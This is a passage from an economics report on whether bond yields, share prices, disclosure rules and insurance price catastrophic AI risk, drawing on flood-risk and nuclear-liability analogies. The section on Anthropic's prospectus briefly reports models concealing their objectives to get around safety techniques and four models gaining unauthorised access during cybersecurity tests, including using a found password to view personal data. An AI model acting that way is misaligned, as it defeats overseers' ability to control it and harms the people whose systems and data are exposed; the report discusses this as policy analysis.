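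Another possibility is that investors think AI will help the US government pay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official budget estimates. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue but saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending, because pensions and health care depend more on the number of old people than on how rich the country is. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue more than spending, and most of the gain would make government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if markets fully priced it, lower yields by about 70 basis points. A note to the same article gives a fall of 101 basis points.

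The first version of the release study found a fall of 9 basis points over 15 days. On the lower figure, a fall of that size would need only about 0.013 points of extra growth. A similar fall could therefore mean slightly faster growth on one theory and much slower growth on another.

The budget theory has two weaknesses. If investors thought the government was less likely to default, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. Bondholders would also have to trust Congress to keep the extra revenue, and Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

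None of these theories easily explains why yields did not rise when AI progress disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointments were mild. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast rose by 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 bad-news releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news ones. But by late 2023 that forecast was already above 95 per cent and could hardly rise further, so it is of little use for judging the later releases.

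### Open models and closed ones

Nearly all of those releases were of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Over 15 trading days on each side of a release, long-term Treasury yields typically fell by about 10 basis points for closed models and rose by about 10 for open ones, so the two movements roughly cancel out when combined.

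A calculation that allows for overlapping windows gives a slightly wider gap. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The gap and the fall around closed releases both hold in most of Björkegren's checks, but in several tests the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the ordinary drift in yields.

The rise in yields around open releases may not reflect fear of catastrophe. Investors who worried about misuse might well see more danger in an open release, because users can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model and nobody can recall it. The simple model predicts higher yields in that case. But expected inflation also rose around open releases, and yields on 30-year inflation-protected bonds rose by only 7 to 9 basis points, which could easily be chance. Open models may also lead more companies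 to borrow money for their own AI systems, which would raise yields even if nobody feared a catastrophe.

Andrews and Farboodi's best results depend on the distinction between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and releases that pushed them back, but Björkegren found no consistent difference between the two. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 dates for mostly open models from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell after good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker. With so few releases, a reasonable change to the list can alter the result, so it would be unwise to infer the total change in investors' beliefs from either sample.

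### What has moved AI shares

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts American companies by how closely their shares usually follow the AI sector. Over the three trading days around each of 29 frontier model releases, shares in the most closely linked companies beat those in the least closely linked by an average of about 1.1 per cent. The gap was about 0.3 per cent around releases from lesser providers. Investors evidently expect better models to bring profits to some companies, and possibly want AI shares as a hedge, as in Chen's model. Over the longer windows that Andrews and Farboodi used, neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 showed a lasting pattern.

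Shen studied whether investors price AI's dangers. She collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, used software to sort them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to seven domains of AI risk. She then tested whether shares that were more sensitive to news in a domain earned different returns. Only the misinformation domain gave a reliable result. Shares that did well when this kind of news increased earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that did badly at those times.

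The label is misleading, since the peaks in this news were mostly about government policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the result to mean that investors want extra return for holding companies that suffer when AI policy is unclear. News about malicious use of AI showed no reliable effect. Shen did not test the domain closest to catastrophic accidents, which covers unsafe and failing AI systems, because none of the topics matched it. The newspaper did print articles about human extinction, but the software did not group them into a separate topic.

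No published study appears to have measured how shares reacted to AI safety incidents, pauses in training or researchers' warnings in 2025 and 2026. Related work covers other shocks. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), for example, looks at news of what AI agents could do. It reports that around one announcement in February 2026, shares fell most sharply at technology-service companies whose work the agents might replace, but it presents this as an illustration rather than a firm test.

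News reports also give financial explanations for the large falls in AI shares. Fortune (2025) linked a drop in August 2025 to Sam Altman's comparison of AI to the dotcom bubble and a study of failed corporate AI projects. Quartz (2026) attributed a fall in June 2026 to fears that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing, which could slow spending on data centres. That month, an analyst told Michigan Public (2026) that the market kept swinging between the view that AI makes companies rich and the view that it is an expensive bubble. Journalists' explanations of a day's trading are often guesses, but none of these includes fear of catastrophe.

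### Why a safety event is hard to measure

Investors may have reacted to the events despite the lack of studies. For most of this period OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so the public could not trade their shares. People could trade shares in their suppliers and corporate backers, but any effect on those shares would be smaller. If a stake in a developer made up a tenth of a backer's value, a 10 per cent fall in the developer's value would reduce the backer's by only 1 per cent.

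One accident would reveal little, even at a listed developer. Suppose an incident raises the yearly chance that regulators shut the company down by 0.1 percentage points. With the share formula and figures used earlier, the price should drop by about 2.4 per cent. If the shares commonly move by 3 per cent in a day, nobody could distinguish that drop from ordinary noise. Averaged over 16 unrelated incidents, the noise would shrink to about 0.75 per cent and the effect would stand out. Researchers would therefore need many surprise incidents, and would need to know when investors learned of each one. That date is not always obvious. Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025 in response to a DeepSeek model that had been public for a week.

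A study of events such as the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face would also need to track competitors' share prices. If one developer's shares fell and its rivals' rose, investors were probably expecting lawsuits, lost customers or a penalty for that company. If all of them fell together, the cause might be stricter regulation of the whole industry or a greater fear of catastrophe, and researchers could not tell which from share prices alone.

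### Which explanations prices can separate

Prices can rule out some explanations when each one predicts a different pattern in prices. The table shows what the simple versions of the theories predict.

| What investors come to expect | Real yields | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is more likely | Rise | All shares lose value; ratios between bonds due in the same year stay the same |
| Growth will be much faster | Rise | Companies expect higher profits |
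| Many households will lose income | Fall | Demand grows for safe bonds and for AI shares as a hedge |
| Public finances will improve | Fall | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper |
| Companies will borrow heavily to build AI | Rise | Companies issue more bonds and pay more to borrow |
| One developer will face a shutdown or a ruinous lawsuit | Little change | That developer's shares and bonds fall, and its rivals' may rise |

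An investor who thought extinction was near would expect high bond yields, but the high yields of 2026 had so many ordinary causes that they are no evidence that many investors think this. In May, yields on 30-year Treasury bonds reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) named AI investment as one cause, along with inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. According to the Dallas Fed (2026), Wall Street expected AI companies to issue about $300 billion of highly rated bonds during the year, which could add to the market up to an eighth as much long-term debt as the Treasury does. In *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), MSCI doubts that this borrowing raised Treasury yields very much.

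In the release studies, yields moved on bonds that have nothing to do with AI profits, so bond investors probably treat some AI releases as news about the whole economy. It is still unknown whether they welcomed or feared that news.

Treasury yields cannot reveal the risk from a particular developer, but the extra yield on that developer's bonds could, much as the extra yield on a school district's bonds revealed its exposure to the sea. MSCI reports that this spread has risen gradually for several of the large cloud companies since their AI borrowing accelerated in late 2025. The most likely reason is that they have more debt. A developer's spread would also widen if lenders came to fear that it would cause a disaster and go bankrupt paying for it. But lenders can lose only what they have lent. A developer with $100 billion of debt would pay about the same spread whether the feared disaster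 would cost $5 trillion or $50 trillion, because lenders would get nothing back in either case.

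## Does disclosure change prices or conduct?

Investors and insurers can charge a developer for a danger only if they know about it, so one remedy is to make companies publish more about the risks they create. Traders and customers could use the information to decide what to pay, and insurers could use it to decide what to charge. Disclosure could also embarrass a company into behaving better, even if prices didn't change.

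In theory, safer companies should volunteer evidence of their safety. Suppose an insurer covers three developers whose expected claims are $10 million, $20 million and $60 million a year. If it cannot tell which are safer, it has to charge each the average, $30 million. The safest developer can save $20 million by proving how safe it is. The insurer must then charge the other two $40 million each, so the second developer has a reason to do the same. The third ends up paying $60 million although it has revealed nothing. But this works only if the insurer can check the evidence, because otherwise all three would claim to be the safest.

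### Flood scores for house-hunters

The best test of climate disclosure is an experiment on the property website Redfin, reported in *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024). From September 2020 to January 2021, Redfin showed flood-risk information to about half of 17.5 million users, chosen at random. For these users, each home's page gave a score from 1 to 10 and the chance of a flood within 30 years, both from the First Street Foundation's model. Users had to scroll about two-thirds of the way down the page to find these figures, and could not filter their searches by score.

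The scores made little difference to people who were already looking at safer homes. Among those who had started with high-risk homes, the scores reduced the flood risk of the homes they viewed by 12 per cent after two months. Redfin's *Homebuyers With Access to Flood Risk Data Bid on Lower Risk Homes*, an earlier company summary, reports a larger effect for people who had started with extreme-risk homes. The effect grew from 7 per cent in the first week to 25 per cent after nine weeks or more, probably because users learned which areas to avoid.

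Offers changed more than searches. Users who had been browsing high-risk homes made offers on homes with risk scores about 57 per cent lower than those chosen by similar users who weren't shown the scores. In Redfin's figures, as reported by Pro Builder, the average score was 3.9 for users who saw the scores and 8.5 for those who didn't. The same share of people made offers in both groups, so the scores changed which homes people wanted but not whether they tried to buy. Users in Democratic and Republican counties responded alike, even though disagreement about climate change affects coastal house prices. People who aren't persuaded by a general forecast may still be persuaded by a score for a specific house.

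The researchers registered the experiment in October 2024, almost four years after it ended, so there was no public plan to stop them from choosing the most striking results. One of them, Fairweather, works for Redfin. But Redfin chose at random which users saw the scores, which makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between people who looked up flood risk and people who did not.

Fairweather and colleagues report that the information also changed house prices. This is harder to establish, because users from both groups could bid for the same house. It is also unclear whether the scores made anyone safer overall, since if a worried buyer avoids a house by a river, someone else may buy it. Total damage falls only if owners strengthen their homes or builders stop building in dangerous places, and four months was too short to find out whether they did.

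### Resistance from sellers and companies

Some American states require home sellers to tell buyers about flood risk or past flooding. In Levin's *Coastal Real Estate Can't Seem To Price Climate Risk*, an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council calls it "absurd" that states want to hide this information from their citizens. Levin wanted Florida to act, and since October 2024 its sellers have had to disclose whether they have filed flood insurance claims or received federal help for flood damage. Until 2024, sellers in New York could skip the state's disclosure form by giving the buyer a $500 credit.

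Gourevitch and Nolte found that overpriced homes were concentrated in coastal counties where sellers do not have to disclose flood risk, as the theory predicts. But residents of those counties also worry less about climate change, so the missing laws may not be the cause. Requiring sellers to disclose past floods also doesn't inform buyers of the danger to a house that has never flooded. A record of past AI accidents would similarly omit dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

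Zillow, another property website, added First Street's scores to its listings in September 2024 and removed them in November 2025. *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025) reports that estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and homeowners had found no way to challenge them. The California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies Zillow with property data, had also questioned the scores' accuracy. Zillow replaced the scores with a link to First Street's website, where buyers have to look up each home themselves.

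The complaint about accuracy deserves to be taken seriously. In Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings*, the listing service's chief executive, Art Carter, says the scores gave whole neighbourhoods a 50 per cent chance of flooding that year, although some had not flooded for 40 or 50 years. If a house had a 50 per cent chance of flooding every year, the probability of it staying dry for 40 years would be less than one in a trillion. If Carter described those places correctly, the scores there were almost certainly wrong. USC Dornsife reports that First Street's founder replied that its data had proved accurate in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, but that does not settle a dispute about floods.

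Zillow's decision did not end disclosure, because Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com kept the scores. But it suggests that scores provoke opposition once they start to prevent sales. Nobody complained during Redfin's experiment, when sellers could not see the scores.

Companies have fought climate disclosure too. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report climate risks likely to affect their business significantly. Larger companies would also have had to report their own greenhouse gas emissions if these mattered to investors. States and business groups sued, and the SEC suspended the rule a month later, before any company had to comply. Under a new administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025. That September, the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered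 the rule or resumed defending it. As a result, we don't know whether the reports would have changed share prices.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The risk section took up about 94 of some 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Facebook, now Meta.

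The best-known warning in Anthropic's SEC filing was that advanced AI built or run without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic also said that its safeguards were incomplete, that people had already got around them, and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company thought insurers might lack the expertise as well.

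In more specific passages, Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said that it might become less able to measure whether the models were aligned with its intentions. It also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

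Investors still bought about 980 million shares at $83 each from Anthropic and its existing shareholders, who raised roughly $81 billion, the largest sum in any stock-market listing.

| Moment in November 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 |
| Close, 20 November | About $89 |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 |

The shares rose 17 per cent above their $83 offer price on the first day of trading, but that rise cannot measure how investors reacted to the prospectus's warning about the possible end of humanity. The prospectus had been public for more than three weeks, so the offer price should already have included any discount for the warning. Banks also tend to set offer prices low enough for the shares to rise when trading begins.

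The danger had also been public before October. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given odds of 10 to 25 per cent that AI would destroy humanity. By 10 September the risk was familiar enough for Semafor to parody the prospectus in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Traders who took these statements seriously had no reason to wait for the actual prospectus before acting on them.

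The rest of the market was also falling. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where Anthropic listed, dropped 2.3 per cent on the first day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Anthropic lost 8.5 per cent the next day, but the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell further, by about 14 and 13 per cent (Singh, *Anthropic's $83 IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares closed below the offer price on 24 November (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Neither the first-day rise nor this later fall is good evidence of whether investors considered the risk of a catastrophe.

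Most importantly, nobody can observe the price of an identical Anthropic that poses no danger, whereas researchers can compare a threatened house with a similar one on higher ground. Suppose investors believed there was a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's figure. With the share formula and the 4 per cent figure used earlier, that risk would reduce the share's value by a fifth. A price of $97 could then mean that investors had priced in the danger and would otherwise pay $121, or that they had ignored it completely.

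Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares for that reason. A low price could therefore reflect worry that Anthropic would spend too much on safety. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which will allow a comparison, but the two companies will also differ in growth, debts and management.

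### What a risk factor is for

Companies write these warnings, which lawyers call risk factors, for people who might buy their shares. American law requires a company to describe the main risks of investing in it. If it leaves out an important one and the shares later fall, buyers may sue. A clear warning makes such a lawsuit harder to win. Adding a warning costs almost nothing, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how dangerous a company is.

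The company does not have to say how likely each danger is, even when it lists human extinction alongside slow revenue growth. It also does not have to count harm to other people unless that harm could also hurt the business.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that Anthropic should also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He uses his own register of 103 AI risks to find omissions in the prospectus, which mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions people losing their skills. Most of his examples are everyday harms, but his argument is stronger for a catastrophe, where the public's losses could be many times larger than the shareholders'.

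Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. The relevant sentence does begin "Concerns have been raised", which leaves open how far the company shares them. Someone who wanted a probability would have learned more from Hubinger's public remarks than from the prospectus.

Others see the warning as an advance. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a prospectus. The State of AI argues that a risk factor differs from Anthropic's earlier warnings, which helped the company market itself as the cautious developer. Anthropic is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus, and it is addressing people deciding whether to invest. After an accident, it would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

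Both views are partly right, because the prospectus gave the warning more legal weight but added little information that investors could use to estimate the risk. The passages about unauthorised access and weakening oversight are more useful than the sentence about extinction, because outsiders can ask what went wrong and whether Anthropic has fixed it.

The law also gives companies conflicting incentives about what to disclose. They have reason to warn about everything in case shareholders sue, but also to avoid admitting anything precise in case victims do. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The safest response to both threats is a broad warning without numbers. A frank developer could end up worse off than a rival that had investigated less and so had less to admit.

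There is little sign that the prospectus changed Anthropic's conduct. The company said it might delay or withhold a model that needed more safety testing, but warned that doing so could hurt its competitive position. Such a warning can prepare investors for that harm, but it does not commit Anthropic to delaying or withholding anything. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models unless its competitors do the same.

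### Disclosures meant for the public

Governments have begun to require information that investors might never ask for. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by harm to the public. The definition covers certain dangers that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

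The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that breaks its published promises can face a penalty. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to California, usually within 15 days. Those reports are confidential, and the yearly summaries that the state will publish from 2027 must be anonymous. An insurer could use the summaries to learn how often incidents happen across the industry, but not which developer has the most.

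The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for more detail. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally bring in independent evaluators. The public may see only summaries. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so even the summaries may not cover every developer in the same way.

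The AI Act carries larger penalties than the Californian law. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could have reached about $138 million. A fine of that size is enough to make a company take its paperwork seriously, but probably not enough to make it delay an important model, unless the Commission also used its power to restrict the model's sale.

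On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

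| Disclosure | What outsiders can see | Value for comparing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Threats to shareholders, usually without probabilities | Low, except for specific incidents |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Moderate, because each company chooses its own tests |
| EU code | Some summaries, while full reports go to the AI Office | Moderate, or high for anyone who obtains the full reports |
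| Outside audits | Depends on what the companies agree to release | Potentially high, if auditors apply the same tests |

An insurer could make better use of these disclosures than an investor. It can refuse to cover a developer until it receives the full EU report, the incident history and the auditor's findings, and it can promise to keep them confidential. A shareholder has much less leverage, and American rules generally prevent a listed company from giving important information to some investors before others. The public documents might help an investor notice that a developer had dropped a test or weakened a commitment, but they would rarely justify a precise difference in price.

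The audits are the most promising of these sources because they could supply the independent proof that the three developers in the insurance example needed. But an audit that examines only internal controls can show that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures are too weak for the model it is building. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, which Weil criticised as developers hiring their own referees.

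An insurer could charge one developer less than another only if auditors ran the same tests on both companies' models and reported the results on the same scale. If the auditors published the results, customers and investors could also use them, much as house-hunters used Redfin's scores. The developers with the worst results would have the same reason to attack the tests as Californian estate agents had to attack the flood scores, and some of their objections might be correct. The auditors would need a way to hear appeals and correct mistakes without letting a developer remove a result just because it was bad for business.

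## Would a premium or a public backstop change what developers do?

Even an accurate price reduces risk only if the people who pay it respond. Florida's homeowners have provided a test, because state law requires insurers to give discounts to owners who protect their homes against storms, for example with shutters or stronger roofs. The discounts are a percentage of the premium, up to 47 per cent, so protection saves more when premiums rise. Suppose an owner pays $3,000 a year and a new $9,000 roof would earn a 30 per cent discount. The roof would save $900 a year and pay for itself in ten years, or in five if the premium doubled. But the owner would also have to find another $3,000 a year for insurance, and someone who had been saving $2,000 a year towards the roof could no longer save anything.

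Shan Ge and three other economists looked for both effects in more than 18 million policy records from 2002 to 2023 from Citizens, Florida's state-sponsored insurer of last resort. Citizens changed its rates in different zip codes at different times, which helped the economists separate the effect of the premium from changes in the homes. According to Brookings' *Uneven adaption*, higher premiums had no statistically significant effect on the average household. When premiums rose, owners in zip codes with expensive homes did more to protect them, and owners in cheaper areas did less. The study infers wealth from local house prices, so it can't show that any particular owner lacked the money to upgrade. But smaller homes cost less to upgrade, and their owners responded more strongly, which suggests that the upfront cost matters.

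Weill and Gourevitch add in *Prospects and Challenges of Risk-Based Insurance Pricing for Disaster Adaptation* that discounts are often too small to cover the cost of doing the work and proving it was done. Only 14 American states make insurers offer discounts for specific protections. Insurers also set premiums one year at a time, while a house may last a century, so an owner cannot count on the discount continuing.

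Large AI developers can afford safeguards, so they should respond more like Florida's wealthier property owners. A start-up might respond like the poorer owners and cut its safety team to pay the premium. The main doubt about the largest developers is whether any discount would be big enough to influence them.

### How large a premium would have to be

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance cover equals less than two days of that revenue, and the $30 million a year it might cost equals about four hours' worth.

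Developers already bear much larger losses without insurance. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet, apparently without insurance money. The settlement was about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but by the third quarter of 2026 it equaled only about eight days' revenue. A fixed penalty or premium can quickly become trivial for a company growing this fast.

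To see how large a premium might lead a developer to delay a model, suppose that a company with Anthropic's revenue has a new model ready that would raise revenue by 10 per cent, and that half of the extra revenue would be profit. Each day of delay then costs about $9 million. Suppose also that the company would use the delay for safety work that halved its insurance premium for one year, that insurance costs 10 per cent of the limit (the highest rate that insurers quoted to Trout), and that no customers would leave during the delay. Apart from Anthropic's revenue and the insurance rate, these assumptions are invented.

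| Delay | Profit lost | Yearly premium needed for the discount to cover the loss | Cover which that premium would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $65 million | $130 million | $1.3 billion |
| One month | $283 million | $567 million | $5.7 billion |
| Three months | $850 million | $1.7 billion | $17 billion |

With $300 million of cover, the discount would be $15 million, which would pay for less than two days of delay. The discount on the $2 billion of cover that Trout would make compulsory would pay for about 11 days. That might be long enough to repeat some tests, but probably not to retrain a model that failed them. Trout expects nobody to sell AI catastrophe cover much above $500 million, far below the $17 billion needed for the discount to pay for a three-month delay.

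The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the safety work halved the premium for three years instead of one, a developer would need only $5.7 billion of cover to recoup the cost of a three-month delay. But if the delay let a rival take business worth 1 per cent of a $1.75 trillion company, it would cost another $17.5 billion, and with a one-year discount the developer would need more than $350 billion of cover to break even. A realistic premium could still persuade a developer to adopt a $5 million monitoring system, but it is much less likely to affect when the developer releases its next model.

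An insurer would have more influence if the law banned developers from operating without insurance. CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that lack liability insurance, so when the United States and its allies cut off that insurance in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply. If developers needed insurance to release a model, an insurer's refusal could likewise block a release, however small the premium. The insurer would then decide which models could be sold, much as a licensing agency would.

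Private premiums are too small to delay a model mainly because insurers cover so little of the possible loss. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof developer, a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe had an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If the developer had to pay that full amount as a premium, halving the risk would save it $5 billion, almost six times the cost of a three-month delay. No private insurer could charge such a premium, because none could pay the claim. A government could charge it in return for a public backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above what private insurers or the responsible company will cover.

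### How the nuclear backstop works

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065, divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into layers. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (last updated August 2025) gives the same main figures.

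| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective charge | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

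Reactor owners pay the retrospective charge only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait more than six years for all the money. Trout and colleagues describe the top layer as the government's, but for large reactors the law only requires Congress to consider further compensation and doesn't specify where the money would come from.

No accident has reached the second layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The average site now pays about $1.5 million a year for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3 per cent of the limit. Insurers quoted Trout rates for AI that were 20 to 33 times higher.

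Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy because it protects the industry from the full cost of its worst accidents. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so victims or taxpayers would bear more than $42 billion. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims money they might not get, or might get much later, through ordinary lawsuits. After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their legal defences.

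Both sides have a point, because the act improves compensation but weakens deterrence. If a company with $30 billion of assets and one reactor had an accident costing $16 billion, it could owe the full amount under ordinary liability. Under Price-Anderson, its insurers would pay $500 million and the company would pay at most $166 million, the same charge as the owner of every other reactor. It would still have strong reasons to be careful, because it would also lose a valuable reactor and perhaps its licence. Victims, meanwhile, could collect the full $16 billion even if the responsible company had only $1 billion.

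Copying the cap would weaken deterrence much more for AI. If five frontier developers shared a $15 billion second layer, each would owe at most $3 billion, about 16 days of Anthropic's revenue. A developer worth $1.75 trillion would no longer risk losing everything in a lawsuit. The government could avoid weakening deterrence by paying victims quickly and then recovering the money from the developer, with no cap on what the developer owed.

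### Two proposals for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop but delay putting it into effect. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool covers the next tens of billions, and the government pays above that. CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures would count, how large the losses must be, and which official would certify them. Otherwise, lawyers could spend years arguing over whether the government had to pay. Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack until January 2024, more than six years later.

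CSIS would set up its proposed incident database first, so that Congress would not have to guess how much cover was needed. It argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers manage on their own, because it would never pay out. But even an unused backstop might lead developers to take more risk and insurers to study the largest losses less carefully, because both would know that taxpayers would cover those losses. CSIS's main aim is to help businesses adopt AI, which may explain why it gives this danger less attention.

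CSIS also recognises that AI differs from nuclear power. A regulator knows where every reactor is, while one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in many industries, making it harder to decide which losses belong to one event. The spread of losses is less of an obstacle to charging developers, since there are even fewer of them than nuclear operators.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a government backstop mainly to make developers pay for risk in advance. Any company training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey. The fee could reflect even the risk of extinction, because the government would collect it before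 anything went wrong. Trout notes that the scheme is more like a tax on risk than ordinary insurance.

Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Suppose 40 per cent say that the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but the experts had predicted on average that only 25 per cent would. The people who gave that answer earn a reward because it was more common than predicted. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Trout would also make independent experts the large majority of respondents, fine anyone who colluded, and possibly ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

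The method rewards experts based on how their answers compare with other people's, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the answers against. If the experts all made the same mistake, the fee would reflect it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

He would spend some of the fees on safety research and add public money according to how many developers supported a project. Under the standard formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would receive $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This would encourage companies to pay for research that also helped their rivals.

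### Whether the fee rewards safety

A backstop can preserve a price signal if developers pay a fee that falls when they become safer. Many public schemes have not charged such a fee. Trout points out that the government used to set nuclear indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. Once an operator had chosen the size of the plant, nothing it did to improve safety could lower the fee.

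| Charge | Who sets it | Whether it falls when safety improves |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site premium | A private insurance pool | Yes, after good inspections |
| Retrospective charge on reactors | The law and the nuclear regulator | No |
| Nuclear indemnity fee | The government | No |
| CSIS's AI backstop | Insurers, for the private layer | Possibly in the private layer |
| Trout's training fee | The government, using expert estimates | Only if the experts assess each developer's safeguards |

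Trout's proposal could repeat the mistake he finds in the nuclear fees. He recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for software efficiency. If the experts estimated only the risk of a typical model of that size, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same fee. It would encourage both to train smaller models but not to make them safer. He also mentions individual fees, but to set those, the experts would need to know a lot about each company's safeguards.

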